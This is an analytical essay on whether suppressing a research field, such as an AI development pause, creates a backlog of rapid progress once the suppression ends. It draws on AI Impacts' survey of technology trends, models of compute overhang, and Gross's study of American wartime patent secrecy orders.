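# Does suppressing a research field create a dangerous backlog when the suppression ends?

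## The backlog argument and what would confirm it

Governments, and sometimes scientists themselves, have held back whole fields of research. The United States kept patent applications secret during the Second World War. The Soviet Union banned genetics in 1948. In 1974 American biologists halted experiments in genetic engineering until they could agree on rules. Each of these was a suppression, meaning a restraint on a field that comes from law, war or agreement rather than from the difficulty of the work. A moratorium is a suppression that the people bound by it agreed to and meant to be temporary.

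All three restraints later ended. Some of the progress that people would otherwise have made may simply have come later, and some may have piled up. A backlog is progress that became possible during a suppression but that nobody made, and that people could make quickly once the suppression ends. According to the backlog argument, a field with a large backlog advances much faster after suppression than before it, too fast for the people responsible for its safety to keep up. The argument is best known today as an objection to pausing AI development, but its logic isn't specific to AI, and several older fields have been restrained and then released.

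Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, set out the reasoning before looking for real instances. In his hypothetical, a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, while chip makers keep improving their chips. When the ban ends completely, developers can train systems with far more computing power than anyone could have used five years earlier. Capability then rises very steeply, perhaps in a single jump, until it reaches the level it would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers have less time to work with each generation of systems than they would have had under steady growth, and everyone else has less time to get used to it.

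An input here means anything a field's progress draws on. Chips are one example, and others include engines for fast cars, steel for large structures, money, trained people and ideas from abroad. The argument holds only if the inputs keep improving while the field that uses them makes no progress.

### How "overhang" came to mean a backlog

AI writers call a backlog an "overhang", a word that originally meant something different. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk given with Carl Shulman about what would happen if AI had to wait for rare insights while computers kept getting cheaper. When the last insight arrived, the world would have far more computing power than one human-level system needs, and its owners could immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". If chips were the bottleneck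 instead, the first such system would need nearly all the capacity of the largest machines available, and it could grow no faster than hardware did. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) likewise defined the term as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists by the time the software does.

The delay in that story comes from a shortage of ideas, not from a pause. Sandberg even suggested deliberately slowing chip progress as a possible precaution.

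The term "overhang" also acquired other meanings. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, applies it to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than before. In March 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”* found no agreed definition and proposed that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. This definition suits the debate about pauses, because a legal limit on training runs can open a gap between what developers do and what they could do. From here on, "hardware overhang" means this AI version of a backlog, in which computing power keeps growing while the systems that would use it are held back.

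Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) is a recent and forceful statement of the backlog argument. It concerns Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while both keep building computing capacity. The paper calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes a runaway process of AI improving AI about five times faster, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, the resulting process would be 25 times faster. Unused techniques would also accumulate, because companies could publish new algorithms that the agreement forbade them to implement. Forethought would prefer to start by limiting chips and let software advance slowly, which resembles Sandberg's precaution of 2010.

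### Resume or catch up

The central dispute is whether a field catches up on lost progress after the suppression ends. Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, described two simplified possibilities. In one, there is an underlying curve of possible progress, and developers who stop for two years return to it when they restart. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves the field permanently two years behind. Stein-Perlman said the truth was somewhere between the two, but did not know where.

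A thought experiment from the same essay helps clarify the dispute. Suppose someone in 2018 had used as much computation on a single training run as OpenAI later used on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If the result would have been only a little weaker than GPT-4, then computing power was what mattered, and a field that has been denied it can catch up by buying it. If the result would have been much weaker, then progress in the years between also depended on something other than computing power.

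Stein-Perlman gives reasons to expect a good deal of the second. A very large training run goes better when the laboratory did one a tenth the size the year before. Progress also leads to more progress, because better systems earn revenue, attract investors and recruits, generate useful data and speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, which makes a full return to the old curve less likely than steadily improving chips alone would suggest. Heninger adds that progress in the input may slow if the suppressed field was a major customer for it. A ban on AI would certainly affect chip makers, for example, while a ban on record-breaking cars would not affect makers of jet engines.

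The answer also determines whether a leading laboratory that pauses alone can recover its lead. It can if developers are able to return to the old curve afterwards, but not if they can only resume from where they stopped. An opponent of a pause who warns of both a violent rebound and a permanently lost lead is therefore relying on both models, and should explain how much the argument depends on each.

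### A model with illustrative numbers

Improvements in hardware and in ideas multiply. The LessWrong entry cites a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms. In powers of ten, the contributions add, so 3 from hardware plus about 4.6 from algorithms makes 7.6.

Suppose a field's capability normally grows tenfold a year, with hardware and ideas each contributing half a power of ten. All the numbers here are illustrative. A suppression lasts two years, in which capability would otherwise have grown by 2 powers of ten. Hardware growth continues at 60% of its normal rate because other customers still buy hardware, and growth from ideas continues at 20% because a few people keep thinking about the field. Over the two years, hardware contributes 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 powers of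 ten, and ideas contribute 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2.

The backlog is therefore 0.8 powers of ten, roughly a sixfold improvement that developers could make without waiting for anything new. The work behind the remaining 1.2 powers of ten still has to be done at the ordinary pace, so the field stays that far behind its old trend even after using up the backlog. At one power of ten a year, the two-year suppression causes a lasting delay of 1.2 years.

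How quickly the backlog comes out is a separate matter. Suppose growth after the release runs at twice its normal speed, or 2 powers of ten a year. The inputs would have supported one of those anyway, and the other comes from the backlog, which runs out after 0.8 years. During that time capability rises about fortyfold, compared with about sixfold under normal growth. This is catch-up growth, meaning progress that is faster than before the suppression and moves back towards the earlier trend. Growth then returns to its normal speed, and the gap of 1.2 powers of ten stays open.

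Changing only the share of hardware growth that survives the suppression gives the following results.

| Hardware growth that continues | Backlog (powers of ten) | Lasting shortfall (powers of ten) | Length of the burst at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 years |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 years |
| 100% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 years |

The size of the backlog depends on how much of the inputs' growth survives, not on the speed of the later burst. At five times the normal pace, the same backlog of 0.8 powers of ten would run out in about ten weeks, while capability rose tenfold, and the field would end up just as far behind trend as before.

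If a share *r* of normal growth survives as potential during a suppression of *T* years, the backlog is worth *rT* years of progress and the lasting delay is (1 − *r*)*T* years. At *m* times normal speed, the burst lasts *rT*/(*m* − 1) years. In the resume-or-catch-up dispute, resuming corresponds to *r* = 0 and catching up to *r* = 1, while the example uses 0.4. The field returns fully to trend only if every input, including ideas, grows as though nothing had happened.

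The right value for ideas depends heavily on what the restraint covers. A ban on all research might push it close to zero, but a cap on computing power alone would leave it much higher if *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is right that such caps would not dramatically slow the invention of better algorithms.

The economist Li Gan also finds a partial recovery, using a fuller model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In this model, the speed of research depends on computing power, which doubles every six months, and on how capable AI already is. Development from the first milestone to the last takes 18 months at full speed. If developers pause for the first twelve months, they finish at about month 23 rather than month 30, so they make up roughly seven of the twelve months they lost.

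### Four conditions for a dangerous backlog

In the model, a backlog can do harm only if the inputs keep growing, because otherwise *r* is zero and nothing accumulates.

People able to use those inputs must also remain. If the experts have retired, emigrated or changed fields, growth after the release may be no faster than before (*m* = 1), with the backlog left unused. From outside, such a field looks the same as one that never had a backlog.

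A third condition is that the restraint ends suddenly and fully. If a regulator loosens it in stages, so that growth runs at only 1.25 times its normal speed, the backlog of 0.8 powers of ten takes 3.2 years to clear, which is hardly a burst. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests a ceiling on training runs that rises gradually rather than one that expires on a fixed date. Heninger doubts that restraints commonly end suddenly and fully, because governments find it easier to enact rules than to repeal them, and milder restrictions often replace a ban.

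Cheating can end a restraint as abruptly as repeal, though, and it becomes more tempting as the backlog grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which the weaker one starts six months behind. The weaker country needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped if it cheats on the first day, but 5.74 months if it cheats after two years, because more computing power is then available to close the same gap.

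The last condition is that safety practice, the rules, habits, tests and trained people that keep a technology from doing harm, lags behind capability. Suppose that testers need eight months to prepare for each tenfold rise in capability. Normal growth gives them twelve months, four more than they need. At double speed they get six, and fall two months further behind with every step. But capability also stood still for the two years before the burst. If testers could use that time, they prepared for three tenfold steps in advance, and the burst contains fewer than two. Whether safety practice lags therefore depends on whether safety work done during a suppression still applies to what comes after it. Stein-Perlman suspects that much of the valuable work has to wait until powerful systems exist to be studied, which would make an early standstill less useful than a later one of the same length.

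### Bans on research, on disclosure and on use

What can accumulate during a suppression depends on what is forbidden. A ban on research stops the learning itself, so any backlog must come from outside the ban's reach, through better instruments, discoveries made abroad, or advances in neighbouring fields. Expertise can also be lost, since a biologist barred from genetics for fifteen years is unlikely to be a good geneticist when the ban ends.

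Under a ban on disclosure, research may continue and those inside may know everything. The clearest example is a government secrecy order, which stops a patent application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The backlog then consists mostly of follow-on inventions that outsiders would have made had they known of the first. Stein-Perlman holds that slowing the spread of ideas creates no overhang. This is plausible for an overhang of computing power but less so for a backlog in general, because outsiders may already have the skills and equipment to exploit an idea as soon as they learn of it.

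Limits on use or export formally leave research and publication free and restrict only the product, so developers keep learning. Stein-Perlman argues that an AI laboratory that may train models but not release them still learns how to build stronger ones and can still share them with safety researchers, while the public gets no experience with them. Such a limit may also slow research less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a rule that makes AI companies wait 60 days before using each new model in their own research. They estimate that the rule would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

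In practice, restraints seldom stop everything that could add to a backlog. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, considered a rule that would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would in effect ban training. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) warns that companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and that engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Both would add to a backlog without breaking the rule.

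### What a historical case has to show

Three outcomes matter in each case: the rate of innovation, diffusion and safety practice. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge or a technology to new people, firms and countries. One outcome can change without the others. The end of a secrecy order could give many more people access to an old invention without leading to any new inventions. A field could also return to its earlier pace of discovery while the safety rules written during the restraint stayed in force.

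Rapid growth in innovation after suppression ends proves little unless it is compared with a counterfactual trend, an estimate of how the field would have grown without the suppression. If the number of papers in a field doubles in the five years after a ban, the field may be catching up, or it may have been doubling every five years before the ban too. Growth from almost nothing also produces large percentage increases. The estimate can be based on the field's own record before the ban, the same field in a country without the ban, or similar inventions that were not banned.

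The cause of the pause matters too. The capacity of optical cables once stalled and then jumped back to its old trend, as the backlog argument predicts. But the episode isn't evidence about suppression, because no one had held the engineers back. Heninger attributes the stall to the technology itself, since the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once.

A burst of progress, where one occurs, is not in itself dangerous. Optical cables improved quickly and endangered nobody. Even for a hazardous technology, speed can increase or reduce the danger, as Gan's model shows. The model separates the danger of having a system of a given power in the world, which accumulates each month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Faster growth after a pause means fewer months spent at each dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, which starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a twelve-month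 pause at the outset lowers that chance by nearly five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13, because a more dangerous system is then present throughout the year.

That result depends on the assumption that a step up in capability is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it, which must be false for the backlog argument to hold. If danger rises more than in proportion to speed, because testers miss faults they would have caught at a slower pace, catch-up growth can make a pause harmful. Evidence for the argument would therefore have to show that the field grew faster after its release than its own trend can explain, and that this speed led to accidents, abandoned precautions or dangerous uses.

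## A search through several hundred technologies for catch-up growth

In December 2023 Heninger looked for evidence of this kind in fields other than AI. The survey, which AI Impacts published, covered several hundred graphs of technical progress, and Heninger reported finding none.

The graphs came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled to find sudden jumps in progress. The database has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and the quantity produced over time. The case studies cover subjects such as bridge spans, ship sizes and chess programs. Heninger looked for graphs with a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then fast growth back to the trend. When he found one, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also tried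 to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

Most of the graphs looked nothing like this. Many had no clear trend to return to, and in many, growth paused and then resumed at the same pace or more slowly. Sudden jumps were rare and more often followed accelerating growth than a pause.

### The land speed record

The closest match was the land speed record. Between 1922 and 1939 it rose from 134 to 369 miles per hour, about 14 a year, mostly in cars with aircraft piston engines. The Second World War stopped the attempts. In 1947 John Cobb raised the record to 394 miles per hour with the same type of engine he had used in 1939, and nobody improved on it for 16 years.

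In August 1963 Craig Breedlove reached 407 miles per hour in a car powered by a jet engine from a fighter plane. Drivers of jet cars broke the land speed record five times in October 1964, and by November 1965 Breedlove had raised it to 601 miles per hour. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, which relies on unverified figures from Wikipedia, puts the rate of progress at 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet car and 164 miles per hour a year just after it.

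This fits the backlog argument well. A fast car depends most on its engine, and engines kept improving during and after the war because air forces wanted better ones. Heninger notes that private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Once they could, builders of fast cars could draw on two decades of progress in aircraft engines.

But the record did not return to its old trend. If it had kept rising at 14 miles per hour a year after 1939, it would have been near 695 when Breedlove first broke the actual record and near 725 in November 1965. The burst therefore cut the shortfall by a little more than half, from roughly 290 miles per hour to 125. Then progress stalled again. The record was 622 in 1970 and 633 in 1983, and it reached 763 only in 1997, a speed the old trend would have reached in about 1968.

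The old trend is a doubtful baseline. The power a car needs to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 369 to 725 miles per hour takes nearly eight times the power, and progress might have slowed even without a war. The size of the jumps also depends on how one fits the trend. When AI Impacts treated all the records since 1898 as a single straight trend, no new record was ten or more years ahead of it. When it used several shorter trends, two of the early jet cars were 12 and 13 years ahead.

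The suppression is also hard to identify. The restraint that mattered was on the supply of engines. No law forbade fast cars, and the war had been over for 18 years when Breedlove made his run. The sport's governing body did require a car's engine to drive its wheels, which excluded jets, and it refused to recognise the 1963 record. It relented in December 1964, but by then drivers had already gone from 407 to 537 miles per hour.

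Heninger gives the case little weight because few people cared about the record. Even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He argues that if the technology had been more important, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and growth would have been steadier. His point is fair for a field where people are free to build, but a legal ban would stop eager developers from starting early, and their eagerness would make the burst larger once the ban ended.

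### Fibre, accelerators and alcohol

The graph for optical cables looked most like the predicted shape. Particle accelerators followed a similar course. Their record energies form three S-shaped curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each design gave diminishing returns until physicists found a better one, and then energies rose quickly again.

Heninger set both aside because technical problems had caused the pauses. One reader objected that growth should work the same way whatever the obstacle was. Heninger answered that the two patterns look alike but have different mechanisms, and the difference matters here. Engineers who are stuck on a hard problem keep their salaries and laboratories and continue working on it, and the burst of progress comes when they solve it. A ban sends many of those people elsewhere. The cable case does show that a field whose experts have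 stayed can quickly make up several years of lost progress.

The survey's one example of a complete ban followed by repeal is Prohibition, when the United States outlawed making and selling alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. A backlog seems plausible because American manufacturing improved a great deal in those years, and distillers and brewers abroad kept producing. If American producers had caught up at once, alcoholic drinks should have become noticeably cheaper to make after 1933.

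Heninger could not find the costs. Before the ban, officials recorded the prices that wholesalers paid for particular goods, but the later statistics give only total spending or total output. The remaining measure is consumption, which was lower after repeal than before the ban. This is weak evidence about technology, because people may also drink less when they are poor, when taxes are high, or when habits have changed. Repeal came in 1933, one of the worst years of the Depression. It was also incomplete, since each state could keep its own ban, and Mississippi did so until 1966.

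### Why a backlog might be rare

Heninger offered three explanations for the lack of examples and called them speculative. The first is that temporary bans seldom end completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the end date approaches, and it now defends the status quo, while the industry on the other side has less money and influence than it had before the ban. Laws with an expiry date might help, but they are uncommon and legislators can extend them. The George W. Bush tax cuts were due to expire after ten years, but in 2013 Congress made them permanent for most people. When a ban does end, some rules usually remain, as they did after the moratorium on genetic engineering.

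The examples show that repeal is hard, but tax cuts are very different from research bans. Heninger's best statistical evidence is Zach Freitas-Groff's study of state referendums with close results. About 40% of the policies that voters narrowly approved were still in force a century later. The other 60% or so had ended, most of them within a few decades, so it is not unusual for a restraint to end eventually.

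This explanation is hard to use against the backlog argument. If bans produce no burst because they don't end, a backlog may still be building up during them. A burst could then follow if a pause did end, whether because a treaty collapsed or because a government ended it as promised.

The second explanation is that a ban drives away money and talent. New technologies often make no profit and depend on investors' expectations of future success, and even a short ban leads investors to look for the next big thing elsewhere. Heninger thinks venture capital might come back quickly. People would take longer to return, because students choose other subjects and experienced workers change careers.

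The third is the point about lost customers: chips might improve more slowly without AI companies to buy them.

### What the search could have detected

The lack of a good example among hundreds of graphs is not strong evidence against catch-up growth, because few of these technologies were ever suppressed, and the rest could not have shown what happens after a suppression ends. Suppose, for illustration, that five of them had been suppressed and released. If 45% of all such releases led to a visible burst, a sample of five would contain no burst about one time in twenty. If the true rate were 30%, it would contain none about one time in six.

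The data are also poorly suited to this search. A useful series must run long enough before the restraint to establish a trend and long enough afterwards to show a recovery, but many of these series have only 15 or 20 yearly points. Bans also interrupt record-keeping, as the missing alcohol prices show, so suppressed technologies are the most likely to be absent from a database. And a curve of costs or top speeds cannot show a surge of new inventions that build on a secret one.

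*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses much of the same data to test more systematically what follows an ordinary setback. It compares two models of the cost of 53 technologies. In both, *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of cost in year *t*, and μ is its average yearly change. The first model is *y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + μ*t* + *e*(*t*), where *e* is a random disturbance that affects only that year. Cost may stray from the trend line, but the next year's expected value is back on it. The second model is *y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*), where *n* is also a random disturbance. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a disturbance is permanent.

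Suppose a product's cost normally falls by 10% a year, as the cost of solar panels has since 1980, but stays at 100 dollars for two bad years. The first model predicts that the cost will catch up with its old trend, reaching about 73 dollars in the third year. The second predicts that the normal decline will resume from 100 dollars, reaching 90. Farmer and Lafond found that the second model gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. They also found signs that good and bad years come in runs, whereas catch-up growth would make good years follow bad ones.

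So technologies do not usually return to trend after a disturbance. This supports Heninger's general conclusion with far more observations than the search for a shape in curves could offer. However, the evidence comes from everyday disturbances, in which nobody was holding the technology back while its inputs accumulated.

A reader of the AI Impacts survey suggested that this might matter because the bottleneck in AI may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In most fields, the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, so a ban leaves little to catch up with. The land speed record, like AI, had one dominant input that other customers paid to improve, and it is the only case in the survey where an outside event caused the pause and faster growth followed. One case can't establish a rule, but the absence of bursts among technologies without such an input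 is weak evidence about those that have one. Another reader proposed a better set of cases to study: products that depend on an input whose price fell sharply when a patent expired.

### Reactors and warships

Heninger used nuclear power to show that people do not expect backlogs in other fields. American reactors became cheaper to build during the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. None of them predicts a return to the old trend, which Heninger estimated would make reactors a million times cheaper.

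The figure of a million comes from fitting a line to data from 1963 to 1966 and extending it for more than half a century. Heninger concedes that the trend would probably not have lasted that long, and the concrete and steel required would have been enough to stop it. The advocates' expectations are a poor guide in any case. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Because the rules have stayed in place, there has been no release to observe.

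One reader thought nuclear power was evidence for a backlog. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that utilities have mostly not built. But the industry lacks the workforce, mines and factories it would otherwise have had. If governments held nuclear power only to the safety standard of other power sources, this reader expected growth to be slow while companies rebuilt the industry, then faster, but never enough to fully make up the lost ground. Heninger replied generally that the survey's examples resemble overhang but differ from it in important ways, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs with no resemblance at all. His reply doesn't really address the unused designs. Still, the reader didn't predict a sudden burst, because the shortage of skilled people would slow the use of those designs.

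Another reader proposed the interwar navies. After the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The total tonnage of the United States Navy then rose from about 2 million in 1940 to 11 million in 1945. The reader considered aircraft carriers the best measure of fighting power and estimated an eightfold increase.

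Heninger found figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. The American navy seemed to show the predicted shape, and perhaps the Italian navy did too, but the navies of the other great powers did not. A naval historian then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with support vessels and seemed at some points to be wrong by a factor of ten. The historian's more important objection was that a navy's size depends mainly on how threatened a country feels. The timing supports this, because the treaty limits lapsed in 1936 but the great expansion came with the war, when the United States would have built a large fleet whether or not a treaty had ever existed. Better aircraft did make the new carriers more formidable, so there may have been some backlog in what each ship could do, which tonnage does not measure.

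Heninger stood by his conclusion that a paused technology usually resumes at its old pace or a slower one, but he allowed that a hardware overhang in AI was plausible and would be bad. Later writers who take the danger seriously have relied more on models than on new historical cases. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a two-year pause still roughly halves the time the weaker country needs to catch up if AI development at full speed takes twice as long as Gan first assumed. But Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing on schedule throughout the pause, which Heninger doubted.

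## American patents kept secret in the Second World War and released in 1945

Patent records can show whether inventors rush to build on an idea that has just become public, which the graphs in Heninger's survey cannot. Between 1940 and 1945 the United States Patent Office ordered the owners of about 11,200 patent applications to keep their inventions secret. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. If a ban on disclosure creates a backlog of follow-on inventions, those inventions should have appeared in the years after that date.

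### How a secrecy order worked

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a description detailed enough for a skilled person to make the invention. In wartime, the enemy can read that description too. Congress first allowed the Patent Office to withhold such descriptions in 1917, but the power lapsed after the First World War. Congress restored it on 1 July 1940, seventeen months before the United States entered the Second World War. The Commissioner of Patents could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense", for as long as the national interest required. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent.

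*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Daniel Gross (2022), uses the records of the agencies that ran the secrecy system to describe how it worked. An application first went to one of the Patent Office's 65 examining divisions. If the senior examiner thought it concerned national defence, he passed it to a special office, where reviewers read it on behalf of the armed forces, the War Production Board, the wartime oil agency and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which funded much of the country's military research. A recommendation from any one of the four was enough to make the invention secret, but all four had to agree to lift an order, which took two to six months.

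Applicants learned of the order from a standard letter and had no right of appeal. They could offer the invention to the government, and sue for compensation if they eventually received a patent.

A secrecy order could restrict commercial use as well as publication. An inventor could keep developing a secret device in private but could hardly license it or sell a product that revealed it. Firms that did research for the OSRD had more freedom because they could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

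The orders covered roughly one in 25 applications during the war, but they were concentrated in a few fields. Among applications that eventually became patents, officials suppressed 71% of those in cryptography in the peak year, 62% in synthetic resins and rubber, 61% in radar and 91% in nuclear reactions. Total applications also fell by nearly half by 1943, as the country put its resources into war production.

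### What the government released and what it held back

On 30 August 1945, three days before Japan formally surrendered, the new patent commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the agencies to discuss how to end the programme. The agencies had 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret. Secrecy orders on all other inventions ended on 30 November, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained. About 18% of the secret patents that Gross traced had already been issued by 30 November, most of them after officials lifted the orders earlier that year.

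Most of the remaining orders concerned nuclear energy. Vannevar Bush, the director of the OSRD, made sure that patents from the atomic bomb project stayed sealed. They typically took almost twelve years to issue, so many became public only in the late 1950s. Gross leaves them out of the analysis.

The wartime evidence therefore comes from technologies that officials were willing to release. In the field they considered most dangerous, the restraint did not end suddenly or fully, so one of the four conditions for a dangerous backlog was not met.

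The records for the rest are unusually good. Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of them became patents. The same archives list thousands of applications that officials considered making secret but didn't. These are a useful comparison group because examiners had thought they were relevant to the war too.

### New words and products appeared quickly

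Gross tracked new vocabulary to find out whether the orders had kept knowledge from spreading. Applications filed between 1940 and 1945 introduced 1,143 word stems new to patent titles, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. He then counted how often each stem appeared in the text of public patents and in the books Google has scanned.

Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than other new words. Their use jumped that year and stayed higher until at least 1955. In books, the average word from a secret patent gained nearly 0.5 uses per million words of text after 1945, while other new words gained about 0.06.

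Secrecy orders and the government's classification of its own research both kept these subjects out of print. The public also had new reasons to discuss wartime inventions. "Fission" became a common word while most patents on nuclear energy were still secret, so the release of patents cannot explain the whole jump. But words from applications that officials had considered and left public show no such jump in books, which suggests the orders did hold back information.

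Products give a second measure of diffusion. Du Pont was the largest American chemical manufacturer and had the most secrecy orders. Gross searched five editions of its product catalogue for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945.

| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents listed (of 45) | Other new terms listed (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 (4%) | 40 (8%) |
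| 1944 | 0 (0%) | 50 (9%) |
| 1946 | 1 (2%) | 59 (11%) |
| 1949 | 3 (7%) | 61 (12%) |
| 1955–56 | 6 (13%) | 81 (15%) |

In 1944 and 1946 the terms from secret patents were almost absent. By 1949 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and by the mid-1950s it had nearly closed. This looks like a mild form of catch-up growth, and the easiest kind, because a firm that has already invented a chemical may need little more than permission to sell it.

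However, the numbers are tiny, and the whole recovery between 1946 and 1949 consists of two terms. The catalogues also don't show why a term was missing. Du Pont may have held back its own product, or it may have been unable to sell one that another firm had invented.

### Later inventions did not surge

Gross measured follow-on invention mainly by patent citations, which are a patent's references to earlier patents. In the 1940s, patent examiners added nearly all citations while checking whether an invention was new. A citation from that period shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

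Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and secret patents received over 50% more citations than typical patents of the same class and year, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. Because most orders ended on the same day, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for months at most. An order delayed the average patent filed in 1940 by two and a half years but caused no measurable delay for one filed in 1945. For each filing year, Gross measured how secret patents differed from public ones in the same class, and then how that difference changed over the war.

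Among firms without OSRD contracts, longer secrecy meant fewer later citations. Gross estimates that their secret patents from 1945 drew roughly 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940, although the appendix's regression table gives 1.77. The 1945 patents were also 12.9 or 14.0 percentage points more likely to receive any citation, depending on the comparison. Since 86% of these patents received at least one citation, the proportional difference is 15% or 16%. Gross's figure of "nearly 15%" is therefore roughly right whether it means percentage points or a proportional increase.

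The restriction to firms without contracts matters much more. In the full sample the difference is only 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. OSRD contractors, who held between 60% and 80% of the secret patents, show no sign of a difference. Secrecy cut inventors at other firms off from one another, but contractors could get permission to share inventions, so follow-on work may have continued among them throughout the war, leaving little to catch up on.

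Several checks support secrecy as the cause. The effect shows up in citations from other inventors' patents but not in a firm's citations of its own work, which the firm always knew about. Applications that officials considered but left public show no similar pattern. Officials also seem, if anything, to have become less selective over time, suppressing about 25% of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40% in 1945. This counts against the possibility that stricter selection made the secret patents of 1945 better to begin with.

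The effect is also concentrated among rarely cited patents. Long secrecy reduced a patent's chance of receiving one or two citations but had no detectable effect on its chance of receiving four or more. Later inventors may have built on important inventions despite the secrecy.

Even with fewer citations in total, there could have been a burst of them after the secrecy ended. If outsiders knew nothing of an invention from 1940 until the end of 1945 and then hurried to exploit it, unusually few patents from 1943 and 1944 would cite it, and unusually many from the late 1940s. Gross tested for this by grouping citations by how many years after the original patent the citing patent was filed.

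Relative to comparable public patents, secret patents from 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to have a successor filed three years later, and 19 points more likely to have one filed four years later. For the 1940 patents, those years fell during the war. At five, ten, fifteen and twenty years, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The 1940 patents seem to have returned to a normal rate of citation without exceeding it. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the originals. The inventions that outsiders would have made during the war do not seem to have arrived later, in a rush or otherwise.

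This is the study's most direct evidence on the backlog argument, but it has weaknesses. The Patent Office began printing citations only in February 1947, so successors filed in 1943 and 1944 count only if they were still waiting for a patent about three years later. This affects secret and public patents of the same age equally, so it should not create a false difference between them, but it means the evidence for a lost generation rests on a fraction of the inventions from those years. To partly fill the gap, Gross traced new words through later patent titles, which go back further than citations. Among firms without contracts, words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than other new words, while those from 1943 and 1944 spread more.

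The other weakness is that the published results skip the sixth to ninth years after filing. For patents from 1940, those years were 1946 to 1949, when a burst was most likely. Patents from 1941 and 1942 partly fill the gap, since they reached their fifth year in 1946 and 1947. Adding up Gross's estimates, secret patents from those two years were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to receive a citation in their fifth year than comparable patents that officials had reviewed and left public. For secret patents from 1945, which had hardly been secret, the figure was 13 points. So the long-secret patents did worse after the release than their importance would suggest, whereas a backlog should have made them do better. The estimates are imprecise, though, and could have missed a modest burst.

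### Firms that left their fields

A burst of research after secrecy ends also needs people ready to do it, and secrecy drove some of them away, because inventors have less reason to do research when they can't patent or sell the results. Some companies learned that the Patent Office could order secrecy only when they received an order. One of them, National Cash Register, stood to lose its British patent rights unless it pursued an application in Britain, which the American order forbade.

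Gross compared the fields in which firms patented before and after the war, including a firm in a field only if it had at least one earlier patent and at least one secrecy order there. The larger the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that officials kept secret, the less likely the firm was to patent there again. Having all of its applications kept secret, rather than almost none, lowered a firm's chance of patenting in the field by 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 in 1951–55 and 25 in 1956–60, compared with the early 1930s.

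The drop was largest among small firms. For those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, it was 67 points just after the war and still 40 points in the late 1950s. Firms without OSRD contracts also left in large numbers, while firms with contracts showed no measurable change. Some firms stopped patenting, especially those that had worked in only one area of technology.

These firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this, because other research suggests that large firms are the most willing to switch from patents to trade secrets, and here small firms changed most. The collapse of military demand in 1945 could also explain why firms left, but the OSRD contractors were at least as tied to the war effort, and they stayed.

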